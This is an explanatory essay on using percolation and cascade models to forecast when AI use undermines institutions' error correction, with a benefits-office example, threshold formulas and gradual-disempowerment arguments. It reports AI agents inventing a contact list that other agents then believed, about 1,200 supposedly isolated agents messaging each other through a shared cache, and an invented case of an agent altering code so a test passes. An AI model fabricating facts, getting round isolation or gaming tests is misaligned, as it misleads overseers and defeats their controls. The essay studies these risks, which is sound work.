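# Can percolation and cascade models predict when AI use undermines error correction in institutions?

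## How institutions correct errors, and how AI could weaken this

Percolation and cascade models are mathematical tools for studying how things spread through a network. Percolation models are used to work out whether something that starts at one point, such as water in porous rock, can get all the way across. Cascade models trace the chain of failures or changes in behaviour that one event sets off. Some writers on AI risk use these terms to describe public agencies and companies, where AI systems now do part of the drafting, deciding and checking. They worry that past some level of AI use, mistakes would spread through an institution faster than anyone in it could correct them. Whether a network model could predict that point depends first on how institutions correct mistakes.

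### One wrong rule in a benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office pays a weekly allowance to people who earn less than a set limit. The law requires the office to average earnings that vary. An official writing a new guidance memo mistakenly tells caseworkers to use the highest week in each month, and a colleague copies the rule into the template that caseworkers follow for every decision. The office makes 500 decisions a month, and in about 40 of them the claimant has irregular earnings and the template gives the wrong result. Some of these claimants lose the allowance, and others receive a demand to repay money they were entitled to keep.

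A supervisor checks one decision in twenty against the template, so a wrong decision passes if it follows the template's wrong rule. Then a claimant appeals. The tribunal checks the decision against the law and overturns it, and the office pays that one person but doesn't change the template. Four more appeals end the same way. At the end of the ninth month, an auditor notices that the office has lost five appeals on the same point and traces the error through the template to the memo. By then the office has made 360 wrong decisions. It withdraws the memo, rewrites the template, reopens the 355 files that the tribunal has not already corrected and cancels the repayment demands.

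Error correction means detecting a wrong decision or record and repairing both it and anything people have based on it. The supervisor in the example detected nothing. The tribunal repaired five decisions, one at a time, but the template stayed in use. Only the audit led to the correction of the template and everything that had come from it.

The same events can be described as a small network. A node is a unit of work, such as a decision, a document, a person or an AI agent, and a link is a route by which an error can pass from one unit to another. The memo, the template, each decision and each repayment demand are nodes, and copying the memo into the template creates a link. A node's degree is the number of links it has. If the caseworkers are left out, the template has a degree of 4,501 after nine months, with one link from the memo and one to each of 4,500 decisions. A decision that led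 to a repayment demand has a degree of two. This difference in degree is why the audit did so much more good than the appeals. A cascade is all the failures that follow from one starting event. In this example, it includes the wrong template, the 360 wrong decisions and the demands that followed from them.

Something close to this happened with Carer's Allowance, a UK benefit for unpaid carers. According to the UK government, guidance on averaging claimants' fluctuating earnings was unclear and did not accurately reflect the law from April 2015 to September 2025. Carers built up debts without realising that they had passed the earnings limit. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) examined the failure, and ministers accepted 38 of its 40 recommendations. The Department for Work and Pensions is to review more than 200,000 cases, and around 25,000 carers could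 be affected. Fixing the errors has taken much longer than finding them. The government was still setting out in April 2026 how it would reassess old cases (UK government, 2026), and the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee complained in a letter that the department intended to keep making demands based on the discredited guidance.

The faulty guidance dates from years before government offices began using language models, so institutions can fail this way without AI. The concern is that AI could remove some of the people who eventually notice such errors.

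### Replacement without a coup

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions through a series of ordinary steps, in which AI systems become cheaper or better substitutes for workers, advisers and officials. In their account, organisations that make these substitutions do better than those that hold back, and the loss of control requires no coup, sudden jump in AI ability or coordinated plan among AI systems.

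Kulveit and colleagues argue that people control institutions partly through explicit choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and clerks can object, stall or leak, so a government that depends on them has a reason to keep them tolerably content. If AI systems produce the revenue and run the administration and the security services, that reason weakens, even though elections continue. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy and culture, and they expect losses of influence in one area to make losses in the others harder to reverse.

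In the benefits office, this could look like the arrangement Niu (2026) describes in *The Chancellor Trap*, where officials still sign the final decision but no longer make most of the judgments behind it. AI systems retrieve and rank the documents, summarise the evidence and draft the decision. Approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, so control shifts to whatever selects the record. Niu takes the pattern from imperial China, where Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow civil service. Over time, these messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, even though his formal powers did not change.

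Some symptoms of this drift are measurable. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits of how officials respond to AI recommendations, since an official who approves them faster than anyone could read them cannot be checking them. The larger claim, that AI makes failures harder to see, is less well supported. Niu compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that, controlling for AI sector growth, those with more capable and more digitised administrations have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This is consistent with Niu's view that such administrations absorb failures internally, out of public sight, but it is equally consistent with their making fewer mistakes. Niu offers the comparison only as a plausibility check, and it can't support a stronger conclusion.

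*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes that Davidson calls very rough, also objects to the whole line of argument. Davidson argues that the convincing versions either assume misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their users do not share, or end with a few humans holding power rather than all humans losing it. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could improve on flawed human judgment, and that a slow problem gives people time to respond as it emerges.

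The point about misalignment matters less for error correction than for human extinction or takeover, because an AI system can apply the wrong rule to every file by following the office's memo exactly as its managers wish. The point about time matters more. It seems right, but it assumes that people can see the problem growing. In the invented office, nine months passed before anyone looked at the template, and the audit was prompted by the few claimants who appealed.

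### Accumulating damage, and the people who push back

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a related account that is closer to a network model. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over years until a triggering event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents after manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and distrust have already weakened society.

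The process has four stages. First, a local disturbance occurs, such as a fault in one AI model. Second, it spreads to systems that depend on that model. Third, it grows, either because other systems build on the flawed output or because the disturbance feeds back on itself. Finally, the whole system crosses a critical threshold and changes abruptly. The link to error correction is the claim that, in the later stages, accumulating damage makes the system less able to correct itself and each new disruption more likely to add to the instability than to fade.

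Kasirzadeh does not quantify the threshold, saying that this is beyond the paper's scope. Kasirzadeh also says that models of these feedbacks still need to be built, then tested against historical data and controlled experiments. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict by arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor for early warning signs. That is a fair argument for collecting data, but it does not specify which signs to look for or how close to collapse they would appear.

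In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide towards disaster without much resistance. Jedlička says both accounts contain only feedback that makes risks worse. They leave out social mechanisms, the recurring processes by which people take up a technology, fight over it and change its course. People act on what they believe about a technology, and beliefs about AI differ sharply. They organise, as the Luddites did against power looms in 1811 and 1812 and as American screenwriters did over AI in 2023. Early choices lock institutions into particular paths. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in different ways and will probably adopt it at different speeds. Some people grow attached to AI systems, while others resist them because they feel their freedom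 is shrinking.

Jedlička's criticism about feedback is slightly too strong in Kasirzadeh's case. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way and writes of a point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain the process. But Kasirzadeh's paper never specifies who does the correcting or how they react as things get worse, and the criticism is right about that. Jedlička offers no predictive model to fill this gap and treats the timing of major social upheavals as very hard to foresee.

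To meet this critique, a network model would have to let people push back. The simplest models assume Jedlička's passive society, because every link passes errors on at a fixed rate and every reviewer catches a fixed share of them. A better model would let review tighten when errors come to light, as it did when the auditor checked the template after five lost appeals. It would let offices abandon an AI system as well as adopt one, partly in response to what neighbouring offices do and what staff and the public believe. Agencies and countries would need different starting rules, and arrangements would need to become harder to undo as more records, contracts and training depend on them. Each addition makes the model more realistic but also adds a quantity to estimate. Pushback does not always help, either. A scandal might double the number of audits, or it might lead managers to hide their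 errors.

### Why a threshold would matter

Percolation models define a tipping point exactly. In a very large square grid of corridors, each corridor has a door that is open or locked at random, with the same chance of being open regardless of the doors nearby. If 40 per cent of the doors are open, a walker starting in the middle is shut in a small pocket of corridors. If 60 per cent are open, the walker can usually go as far as they like. The change happens around a threshold, which on an endless square grid is exactly 50 per cent. Below it, every pocket is finite, and above it, there is a connected set of corridors that never ends. Networks with other shapes have other thresholds.

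In an institution, the corridors stand for links between desks, and an open door stands for a link along which an error passes and survives review. Suppose AI drafting makes staff slightly less likely to question what they receive, so that the share of open doors rises from 44 per cent to 46, 48, 50 and then 52. Up to 50 per cent, managers see errors that stay local, though they spread slightly further at each step. At 52 per cent, an error that starts at one desk can spread across a large part of the institution. Steady growth in AI use would have caused a sudden loss of correction, and the institution's good record up to that point would have given little warning.

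This picture simplifies a real office. Offices are not square grids, and in a network of a few hundred nodes the change is spread over a range of values. The doors are also unlikely to be independent, because two desks that use the same AI model may well miss the same mistake. The most important limitation is that percolation models don't show how AI use opens or closes doors. To study that, we need to know AI saturation, the share of an institution's work that AI systems do, with separate figures for drafting, deciding and reviewing. More AI drafting may open doors, but more AI reviewing could close them. A system that compared every decision with the law itself, rather than with the template, might have caught the wrong rule in its first week. Only measurement can settle which effect is larger in a given office.

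### Three claims that need separate evidence

Warnings about AI in institutions often conflate three claims: that errors will become more common, that they will spread further, and that people will lose the ability to reverse them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction for catastrophic risk in general. They argue that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others.

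Suppose the benefits office starts adopting three wrong rules a year instead of one. If supervisors, tribunals and auditors work as well as before, the office has about three times as much to repair, but each error spreads no further than it used to. Counts of AI mistakes are evidence only of how common errors are.

Suppose the office adopts fewer wrong rules than before but shares a drafting system with forty other offices, so that one bad rule reaches all of them. Errors are rarer but spread further, and the total harm may well be greater. Percolation models address this claim, and evidence for it has to come from tracking particular errors from one unit of work to the next.

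Whether a failure is irreversible depends on whether it can still be repaired. The carers' case ran for ten years and affected a great many people, yet the UK government can still reopen the files, because the records exist and officials have the authority and knowledge to decide the cases again. Crossing a percolation threshold can also be reversed. In the simple model, locking enough doors takes the grid back below 50 per cent, and new errors stay local again. A claim of irreversibility needs a further mechanism, and *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes one. In its account, human deliberation comes to look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills that deliberation needs and can no longer contest what the AI systems decide.

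Every step in that loop is open to question. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, since they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Error records would not show whether an office still had these. A more direct test would be to switch the AI system off for a week and see whether staff could decide cases correctly without it.

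## Drawing an office's work as a network

A forecaster first has to choose which outcome to predict and how to draw the office as a network. Both choices affect the prediction, and percolation theory doesn't determine either.

### Choosing what to predict

A forecaster could predict the share of wrong decisions still standing after a set time. In the invented benefits office, the tribunal had corrected only five of the 360 wrong decisions by the end of the ninth month, so almost 99 per cent were still standing. The forecaster could instead predict the size of the largest group of linked errors, which here is the memo and the cascade that followed from it. A third option is the time to repair, which was more than eight months for a claimant who lost money in the first few weeks and did not appeal.

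One of these measures can change while another barely does. If the auditor had come at the end of the third month, the office would have made 120 wrong decisions instead of 360, but nearly all of them would still have been uncorrected the day before the audit. A faster tribunal would have shortened the wait for the five people who appealed but left the size of the group almost unchanged. A plain percolation model predicts only the size of the group. Predicting the other two measures requires a model that also includes time and repairs.

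A different kind of outcome is the loss of human power to decide. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure this loss using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are humans and how many are AI systems.

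Suppose that five officials set the benefits office's earnings rules by majority vote. Any three can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI could erode human control. People could lose their places in the decision, AI systems could gain places, or AI systems could shape which options people see. The table applies each pathway to the committee.

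| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three officials, after the office abolishes two seats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three officials and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two officials and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Five officials, with an AI system choosing the options | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| One AI system, whose recommendation is binding | 1 | 1 | 0 |

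With two AI systems on the committee, the three officials can still settle any question if they agree. If a third seat goes to an AI system, the two remaining officials can't settle anything without an AI vote, and the three AI systems can settle any question on their own if they agree. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, so the change shows only in which members they contain.

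Counting votes misses agenda control. If an AI system picks which two of six draft rules a committee considers, all five officials keep their votes, but no majority of three can pass any of the other four. To account for agenda control, a forecaster would have to count the AI system as a member of every coalition that can get a rule adopted. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle, because people would not know which options they had lost. It is similar to Niu's account of officials who sign decisions after an AI system has selected the evidence.

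The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, as in the last row of the table. The definition does not specify who belongs to the coalition, so a human chair who decided everything alone would also meet it. When such a coalition has only one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies similar mathematics to combining beliefs, calls that member a dictator. That definition does not specify whether the dictator is human either.

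Boudreaux argues that people could not easily leave this state because the AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly. None of these reasons follows from counting coalitions. If a ministry can rewrite the committee's rules, the officials could get their votes back within a week, so a forecaster would also need to know who is decisive in the ministry.

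The coalition model measures the staff's power to decide, which a model of spreading errors leaves out. If an office's AI systems made every decision correctly, there would be no errors to spread, but the staff would have no power to decide. In the Carer's Allowance failure, by contrast, officials kept their authority and the guidance was still wrong for ten years. The two models also need different data. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI system controls. The override rate is hard to interpret because it can fall either when officials stop checking or when the recommendations improve.

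### Choosing the nodes and links

To forecast errors, a modeler must next choose what the nodes represent. Decisions make good nodes because each one is right or wrong, but a network of decisions alone leaves out a template that made many of them wrong. Adding documents as nodes includes it. People are better nodes for studying how habits spread, but it is harder to define what it means for a person to be wrong when one caseworker handles hundreds of files, some correctly. With AI agents, one product may be running as fifty separate copies. Giving each copy its own node would show the separate tasks, but it would also suggest that the copies are independent workers, when they may all share the same faults.

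Links can spread errors in different ways. A message can pass an error to one recipient, while a shared file can pass it to everyone who opens the file. Copying text also copies any errors in it. A precedent can affect a decision made years later. An approval lets work move on, but it also gives someone a chance to stop an error. A link shows only that an error could pass, so how often errors do pass must be measured separately.

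Two reasonable drawings of the same office can give very different degrees. Suppose ten caseworkers share a file of notes on difficult cases. One drawing makes the file a node and links it to each caseworker, so the file has a degree of ten and each caseworker has a degree of one. Another drawing leaves out the file and links every pair of caseworkers, because a mistake in anyone's notes could reach any of the other nine. In that drawing, each caseworker has a degree of nine, and there are 45 links instead of ten.

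The chance of an error passing along each link has to change as well. If half the caseworkers' errors get into the file, and a given reader picks up half the errors in it, a quarter of errors pass from one caseworker to another. A forecaster who measured 50 per cent on the first drawing and used it in the second would be using twice the true rate on every link.

### Direction, loops and time

Direction can matter even more. Percolation models rely on the mean excess degree, written κ, which is the average number of onward links an error meets after arriving at a node along one link. Without the repayment demands, the example has one memo linked to one template, which is linked to 4,500 decisions. If errors could travel both ways, a random link followed in a random direction would lead half the time to the template, which has 4,500 onward links, and otherwise to the memo or a decision, which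 have none, so κ would be 2,250. But if errors travel only from the memo to the template and from there to the decisions, just one of the 4,501 links leads to the template and the rest lead to decisions, so κ is about 1.

The lower figure is right only if nothing goes back from the decisions to the template, but offices reuse their records. If staff revising the template copied wording from ten old decisions, κ would rise to about 11, and the wrong rule could return to a template that someone had already corrected. An AI drafting system that searches past decisions for examples could create many more of these return links.

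Appeals also create loops, which can carry corrections. A rule that the office must check the template whenever it loses an appeal would add one link to the drawing and could have stopped the wrong decisions after the first appeal.

Links also have dates, so a wrong rule can't enter a decision that the office closed before anyone wrote the rule, unless someone reopens the file. An error in a closed file can still spread whenever someone reuses the file. The network can show this order by giving each version of the template its own node, which turns a loop into a chain running forward in time.

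In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) uses three software changes to the same file to show how much dates can matter. Change A is open from day 0 to day 2, B from day 1 to day 4, and C from day 3 to day 5. A change can pass on a fault only when it is finished, and only to a change that is still open. If the fault has a 50% chance of passing each time, a fault that starts in A affects 1.75 changes on average, counting A. A fault that starts in C affects only C, because A and B have already closed. A drawing without dates gives an average of 1.75 in both cases.

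Lentz, Selhorst and Sokolov measured this problem in real networks in *Unfolding accessibility provides a macroscopic approach to temporal networks* (2012). Their "causal fidelity" is the share of routes in an undated drawing that are still possible when each step has to happen after the one before it. It was 0.99 for face-to-face contacts at a three-day conference, 0.72 for pig sales between German farms and 0.38 for sexual contacts between prostitutes and their customers. In the last case, an undated drawing would show more than twice as many routes as really existed. An office's figure would depend on how long its files stay open and how often staff reuse old ones.

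### What workflow logs contain

Many offices have dated records of how files move. In a traditional event log, each entry gives a case, an activity and a time, as van der Aalst and Berti explain in *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (2020). Entries may also name the person who did the work. Analysts can turn such a log into a network by counting the times one person passes work to another, which *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025) calls handovers of work.

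One log of an office's work can produce several networks. *Cancer Research UK Drug Discovery Process Mining* (2018) presents three from the same organisation. The first links staff to the colleagues they handed work to, the second links staff who gave work to a colleague and later took it up again, and the third links staff who worked together. A forecaster would have to decide which of these relationships could spread the error in question.

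The choice of case also matters. Van der Aalst and Berti take eight events from a shop's records of orders and deliveries. If each order is a case, only four events remain, because the delivery events don't name an order. If each item is a case, the eight events become 20, because an order for three items now appears three times. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) warns that a poor choice of case can also make it look as if staff repeated work when they did not. This could add false loops to a model of error correction.

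A log of the benefits office's work would naturally treat each claimant as a case. It would omit the memo and the template, because they belong to no particular claimant. A network of handovers drawn from this log would include the caseworkers and the supervisor, but would show no links to the colleague who put the wrong rule into the template. Van der Aalst and Berti solve this by letting one event in the log refer to several objects, such as a claim, a claimant and a template.

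A better log would still have gaps. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) points out that an organisation's data may show only some of the activities people carried out and documents they produced. A log might show that a caseworker opened the template, but not whether the caseworker followed it or took advice from a colleague over lunch. AI could help, because a drafting system can save a list of the documents it used for each draft.

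AI agents can also create links that nobody recorded. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a second agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents found the file and took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for the list. A network drawn only from messages would have left out the file, which helped spread the error.

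In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared software cache, a link that no organisation chart would have shown. Russo argues that researchers should treat a connection missing from the records as unknown rather than absent. Researchers can run the model twice, once with only the recorded links and once with plausible hidden ones added. If the forecasts differ, the office needs better records before it can rely on either.

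### What AI changes in the model

Once the network is drawn, AI can affect the forecast through six inputs, two of which describe what happens along a link. The uptake probability, r, is the chance that an error enters the next unit of work, before anyone reviews that unit. The catch rate, c, is the share of a unit's errors that its review detects.

| Input | How AI could make errors spread or accumulate | How AI could help |
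|---|---|---|
| Error rate | A drafting system invents facts or rules | It makes fewer slips in routine calculations |
| Uptake probability (r) | Agents accept one another's free-text output | Structured forms reject incomplete information |
| Catch rate (c) | Reviewers face more drafts than they can read | An AI reviewer checks every decision against the law |
| Mean excess degree (κ) | Many offices draw on one drafting system | Each draft starts from the law instead of a shared template |
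| Speed | Wrong decisions build up before anyone appeals | Staff find and reopen affected files sooner |
| Correlation | The drafter and the reviewer share a model and its blind spots | A reviewer built differently notices what the drafter missed |

Reid and colleagues identify several of these risks in systems of AI agents, including free-text handovers, shared models and work that moves too fast for human review. Even the direction of an effect can be hard to guess. For example, if the benefits office worked faster and made ten times as many decisions each month, nine months of the wrong rule would produce 3,600 wrong decisions instead of 360. But more claimants would also appeal, and the auditor might notice the pattern sooner.

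For the same reason, the percentage of work done by AI can't serve as the threshold. Suppose that AI drafts every decision in two offices, while people do all the deciding and reviewing. In both offices, each unit of work is linked to five later ones, and without review an error would have a 50 per cent chance of passing along each link. Reviewers in the first office catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them, which lowers that chance to 10 per cent. Each error then produces an average of 0.5 new ones, and the chain dies out. Reviewers in the second office catch only 40 per cent, so the chance is 30 per cent. Each error then produces an average of 1.5 new ones, and the chain can keep growing.

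AI saturation is identical in the two offices. If the second office added an AI reviewer that raised the catch rate to 80 per cent, AI would be doing more of the work and errors would die out again. Real data show a similar lack of connection. Russo calculated thresholds for code repositories using only changes written by AI agents, and they ranged from a 0.35 per cent chance of crossing a link to no threshold at all. To predict that correction will fail when AI does, say, 70 per cent of an office's work, a forecaster would need to measure how all six inputs change as that percentage rises.

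## Calculating when one error keeps spreading

In the two offices that differed only in their catch rates, every unit of work had exactly five onward links, which made the arithmetic easy. In real offices the number varies, since one template may feed thousands of decisions while most letters feed nothing. A forecaster then needs an average number of onward links, but the mean degree, which is the simple average across all units of work, gives the wrong answer.

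### From links to a threshold

Errors travel along links, so they reach well-connected nodes more often than poorly connected ones. An error that follows a random link is ten times as likely to reach a node with ten links as a node with one, because ten times as many links lead there.

To turn this into a formula, let k stand for a node's degree. The chance that a random link leads to a node of a particular degree is that degree, times the share of nodes that have it, divided by the mean of k. The error used one of the node's links to get there, so k − 1 links lead onward. Multiplying the chance by k − 1 and adding up the results for every degree gives the mean excess degree:

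κ = (mean of k² − mean of k) / mean of k

The crossing probability, q, is the chance that an error passes along a link and survives review. One error therefore produces an average of qκ new errors. This number is the branching ratio, R:

R = qκ

The new errors together produce R² more, those produce R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of a cascade, counting the original error, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). That is two errors when R is 0.5, ten when R is 0.9 and a hundred when R is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. R equals 1 when q = 1/κ, the percolation threshold, above which an error can reach a fixed fraction of a very large network.

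The cascade formula is idealised because it treats the starting node like all the later ones. An error that begins at a random node has, on average, only (mean of k) links to spread along in its first step. Newman derives the corrected average cascade size, 1 + q(mean of k)/(1 − qκ), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*. Both versions grow without limit as q approaches the same value, so the correction doesn't change the threshold.

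Newman was studying infections. Callaway, Newman and colleagues, in *Network robustness and fragility*, derived the threshold for random networks with any mix of degrees. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, reached an equivalent condition by asking how many machines would have to crash before the internet broke into pieces. They credit Molloy and Reed with deriving it earlier by another method. The same calculation applies to an office tracing its errors, although the office wants to avoid the large connected group that an internet engineer wants to preserve.

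### Why a few well-connected documents matter

The formula for κ can be rearranged as the mean of k, minus 1, plus the variance of k divided by its mean. If two networks have the same mean k, the one where k varies more has the larger κ and so the lower threshold.

Russo illustrates this with two patterns of ten software changes. In the first, the changes form a ring, and each links to two others. The mean degree is 2 and κ is 1, so the threshold is 100 per cent and no error could keep spreading. In the second, one large change links to the other nine, which have no other links. This pattern has fewer links, with a mean degree of 1.8, but the mean of k² is 9, so κ is (9 − 1.8)/1.8 = 4 and the threshold is only 25 per cent.

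A fault in that second pattern could never travel more than two links, because no node is further away than that. The 25 per cent figure applies to a very large, randomly wired network whose nodes have the same mix of degrees. Mathematicians call this the configuration model. Russo calls 1/κ a "reference threshold" to stress that it belongs to the random network, not the real one.

Ignoring differences in how many contacts people have can make the threshold look much higher than it is. In one of Newman's examples, a disease spreads through a network in which most people have few contacts and some have many. The formula puts the threshold at a transmission probability of 0.329, and simulations with 100,000 people gave 0.32. A model in which everyone mixes evenly, with the same average number of transmissions per person, puts it at 0.558, so a forecaster using that model would wrongly call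 a transmission probability of 0.45 safe.

The threshold almost disappears in the most uneven networks. Cohen and colleagues studied networks in which the share of nodes with degree k falls as a power of k. If that power is 3 or less, the mean of k² grows with the network and the threshold falls towards zero. They estimated that more than 99 per cent of the internet's nodes would have to fail at random before its main connected group collapsed. But such networks depend on their hubs. Callaway and colleagues found that removing the best-connected 1 per cent of nodes was enough to break up one such network. In an office with a similar structure, spot checks spread evenly over all documents would help little compared with careful checks of the few that everyone copies.

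### Adding review to the calculation

An error crosses a link only if the next unit of work takes it up and that unit's review misses it. If r is the uptake probability and c is the catch rate, the crossing probability is q = r(1 − c).

Suppose an office has a κ of 8 and an uptake probability of 0.25. Unaided reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them, and reviewers who rely on an AI assistant catch 40 per cent. All four numbers are invented, and a good AI assistant could instead raise the catch rate. With only unaided review, q is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and R is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. With only AI-assisted review, q is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and R is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2. If the office mixes the two at random, R rises linearly from 0.4 to 1.2 as the share of AI-assisted review grows.

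| Reviews that are AI-assisted | Average catch rate | Crossing probability (q) | Branching ratio (R) | Idealised cascade size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 5% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 70% | 52% | 12% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 74% | 50.4% | 12.4% | 0.992 | 125 |
| 75% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.00 | No limit |
| 100% | 40% | 15% | 1.20 | No limit |

R reaches 1 when 75 per cent of reviews are AI-assisted. Raising the AI-assisted share from zero to 50 per cent adds about three errors to the average cascade, while raising it from 70 to 74 per cent adds a hundred. Over that later increase, the catch rate drops by less than two percentage points, which a manager could easily put down to chance. The inputs are invented, and modest changes to them would move the 75 per cent threshold a long way.

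The office could also change its documents instead of its reviewers. If all review is AI-assisted, R stays below 1 as long as κ is below 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Splitting one heavily used template into several might bring κ below that limit. Russo suggests a similar rule for software projects, which would accept new changes only while the κ of their open changes stays below 1/q.

The straight line in the table depends on the office assigning AI-assisted reviews at random. Suppose that one link in ten leads to a template with 80 onward links, and the other nine lead to decisions with none. The average is still 8. If each link gets one review, the office could use AI assistance for every review of a decision, 90 per cent of the total, and R would stay at 0.4 because people would still check the templates without AI. If it used AI assistance only for reviews of templates, 10 per cent of the total,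 R would be 1.2. Newman found an extreme case of the same effect. If a person's chance of passing on a disease is inversely proportional to their number of contacts, no epidemic is possible, however contacts are distributed across the network, because each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

The formula also assumes that each crossing is an independent event. Newman showed that if crossing probabilities vary independently of one another and of the network's structure, only their average matters for the threshold. But crossings from the same node often succeed or fail together, because a persuasive memo persuades most of its readers. Kenah and Robins (2007) corrected Newman on this point in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*. In their example, everyone has two contacts. Half of the people would infect both contacts if they caught the disease, and the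 other half would infect neither, so half of all outbreaks stop at the first person. A model that treats the two contacts as separate coin tosses predicts that only a quarter do. Kenah and Robins found that this kind of correlation doesn't change the threshold or the average outbreak size below it, but does change the distribution of outbreak sizes and the chance of a large epidemic.

Correlation along a chain is a bigger problem for the calculation. Suppose half of an office's errors look so plausible that they cross every link at twice the average rate, and the other half never cross any. If the average R were 0.8, the plausible errors would have an R of 1.6. Russo notes that the formula does not cover shared influences of this kind.

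### Faults that survive the repair of their source

Russo's main contribution is applying this formula to records of real work by AI coding agents. The agents propose changes to a repository, the shared store of a program's files, and each change stays open until someone merges it into the program or closes it. Russo draws a contention link between two changes if they are open at the same time and modify at least one common file.

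The paper gives an invented example of how a fault might cross such a link. One agent rewrites the function that decides which days belong to a billing period and mistakenly leaves out the last day. The change passes review because its tests check only dates in the middle of the month. A second agent, working in the same file, adds a function that calculates the length of a billing period. When the first change merges, the second agent updates its copy of the program, and one of its tests fails because it compares the new function with the faulty one. The agent makes the test pass by leaving out the last day as well, so the program now gives March 30 days. Undoing the first change no longer fixes the error, and a third change that calculates charges from the length of the period could pick up the same mistake.

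Russo calls the second agent's step "incorporation". It differs from a common cause, in which one fault makes many units fail without spreading from one to another. If a broken module made ten changes fail their tests, and none of the agents altered its own work in response, repairing the module would clear all ten failures. The benefits office faced incorporation, because correcting the template did not fix the 355 wrong decisions already on file.

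In Russo's model, q is the product of three probabilities: that the receiving change is exposed to the faulty one, that it incorporates the fault, and that review and testing miss the result. The product of the first two corresponds to the uptake probability r, and the third corresponds to 1 − c.

Russo reconstructed the contention links among 33,105 changes that AI agents submitted to 2,731 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The average change had 2.6 links. Pooling all the changes gives a κ of 107.6, about forty times as many onward links as the average would suggest, and a threshold of 0.93 per cent. No repository has that threshold, because pooling combines thousands of separate projects into one.

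No changes contended in 1,972 of the repositories, and another 287 had too few links to calculate a threshold. The median threshold in the remaining 472 was 56 per cent, and in about a third of those, no value of q would allow a fault to keep spreading in the reference network. Busier repositories were more exposed, with a median of 7.5 per cent among the 29 that had at least a hundred changes. Thirteen repositories had thresholds below 5 per cent, and they held 42.5 per cent of all the changes. In a random network with the same degrees as any of these thirteen, a fault that crossed 5 per cent of links would keep spreading.

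Several details make that result less alarming. A single coding product wrote 95.9 per cent of the changes in the thirteen repositories, so the concentration largely reflects how people used that product. Links also accumulated over seven months, and one change had 731 of them, although no repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once. Many links run through files that may seldom contain faults. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 0.35 per cent, documentation and the settings for automated testing accounted for 96 per cent of contention. Counting only shared program code cuts its κ from 283 to 25, which raises the threshold to about 4 per cent. The overall pattern is more robust than the individual figures, since the threshold stays below 5 per cent in ten of the thirteen repositories when only code is counted.

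The largest gap is that nobody has measured q, the probability that a fault crosses a link, in any of these repositories. Russo's pilot, with twenty pairs of changes, produced no usable trial. The study can therefore identify where a fault would have many routes to spread, but not whether it would keep spreading. In a repository with a threshold of 4 per cent, a fault could keep spreading if q were 10 per cent, but not if it were 1 per cent.

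### Simulations and testable predictions

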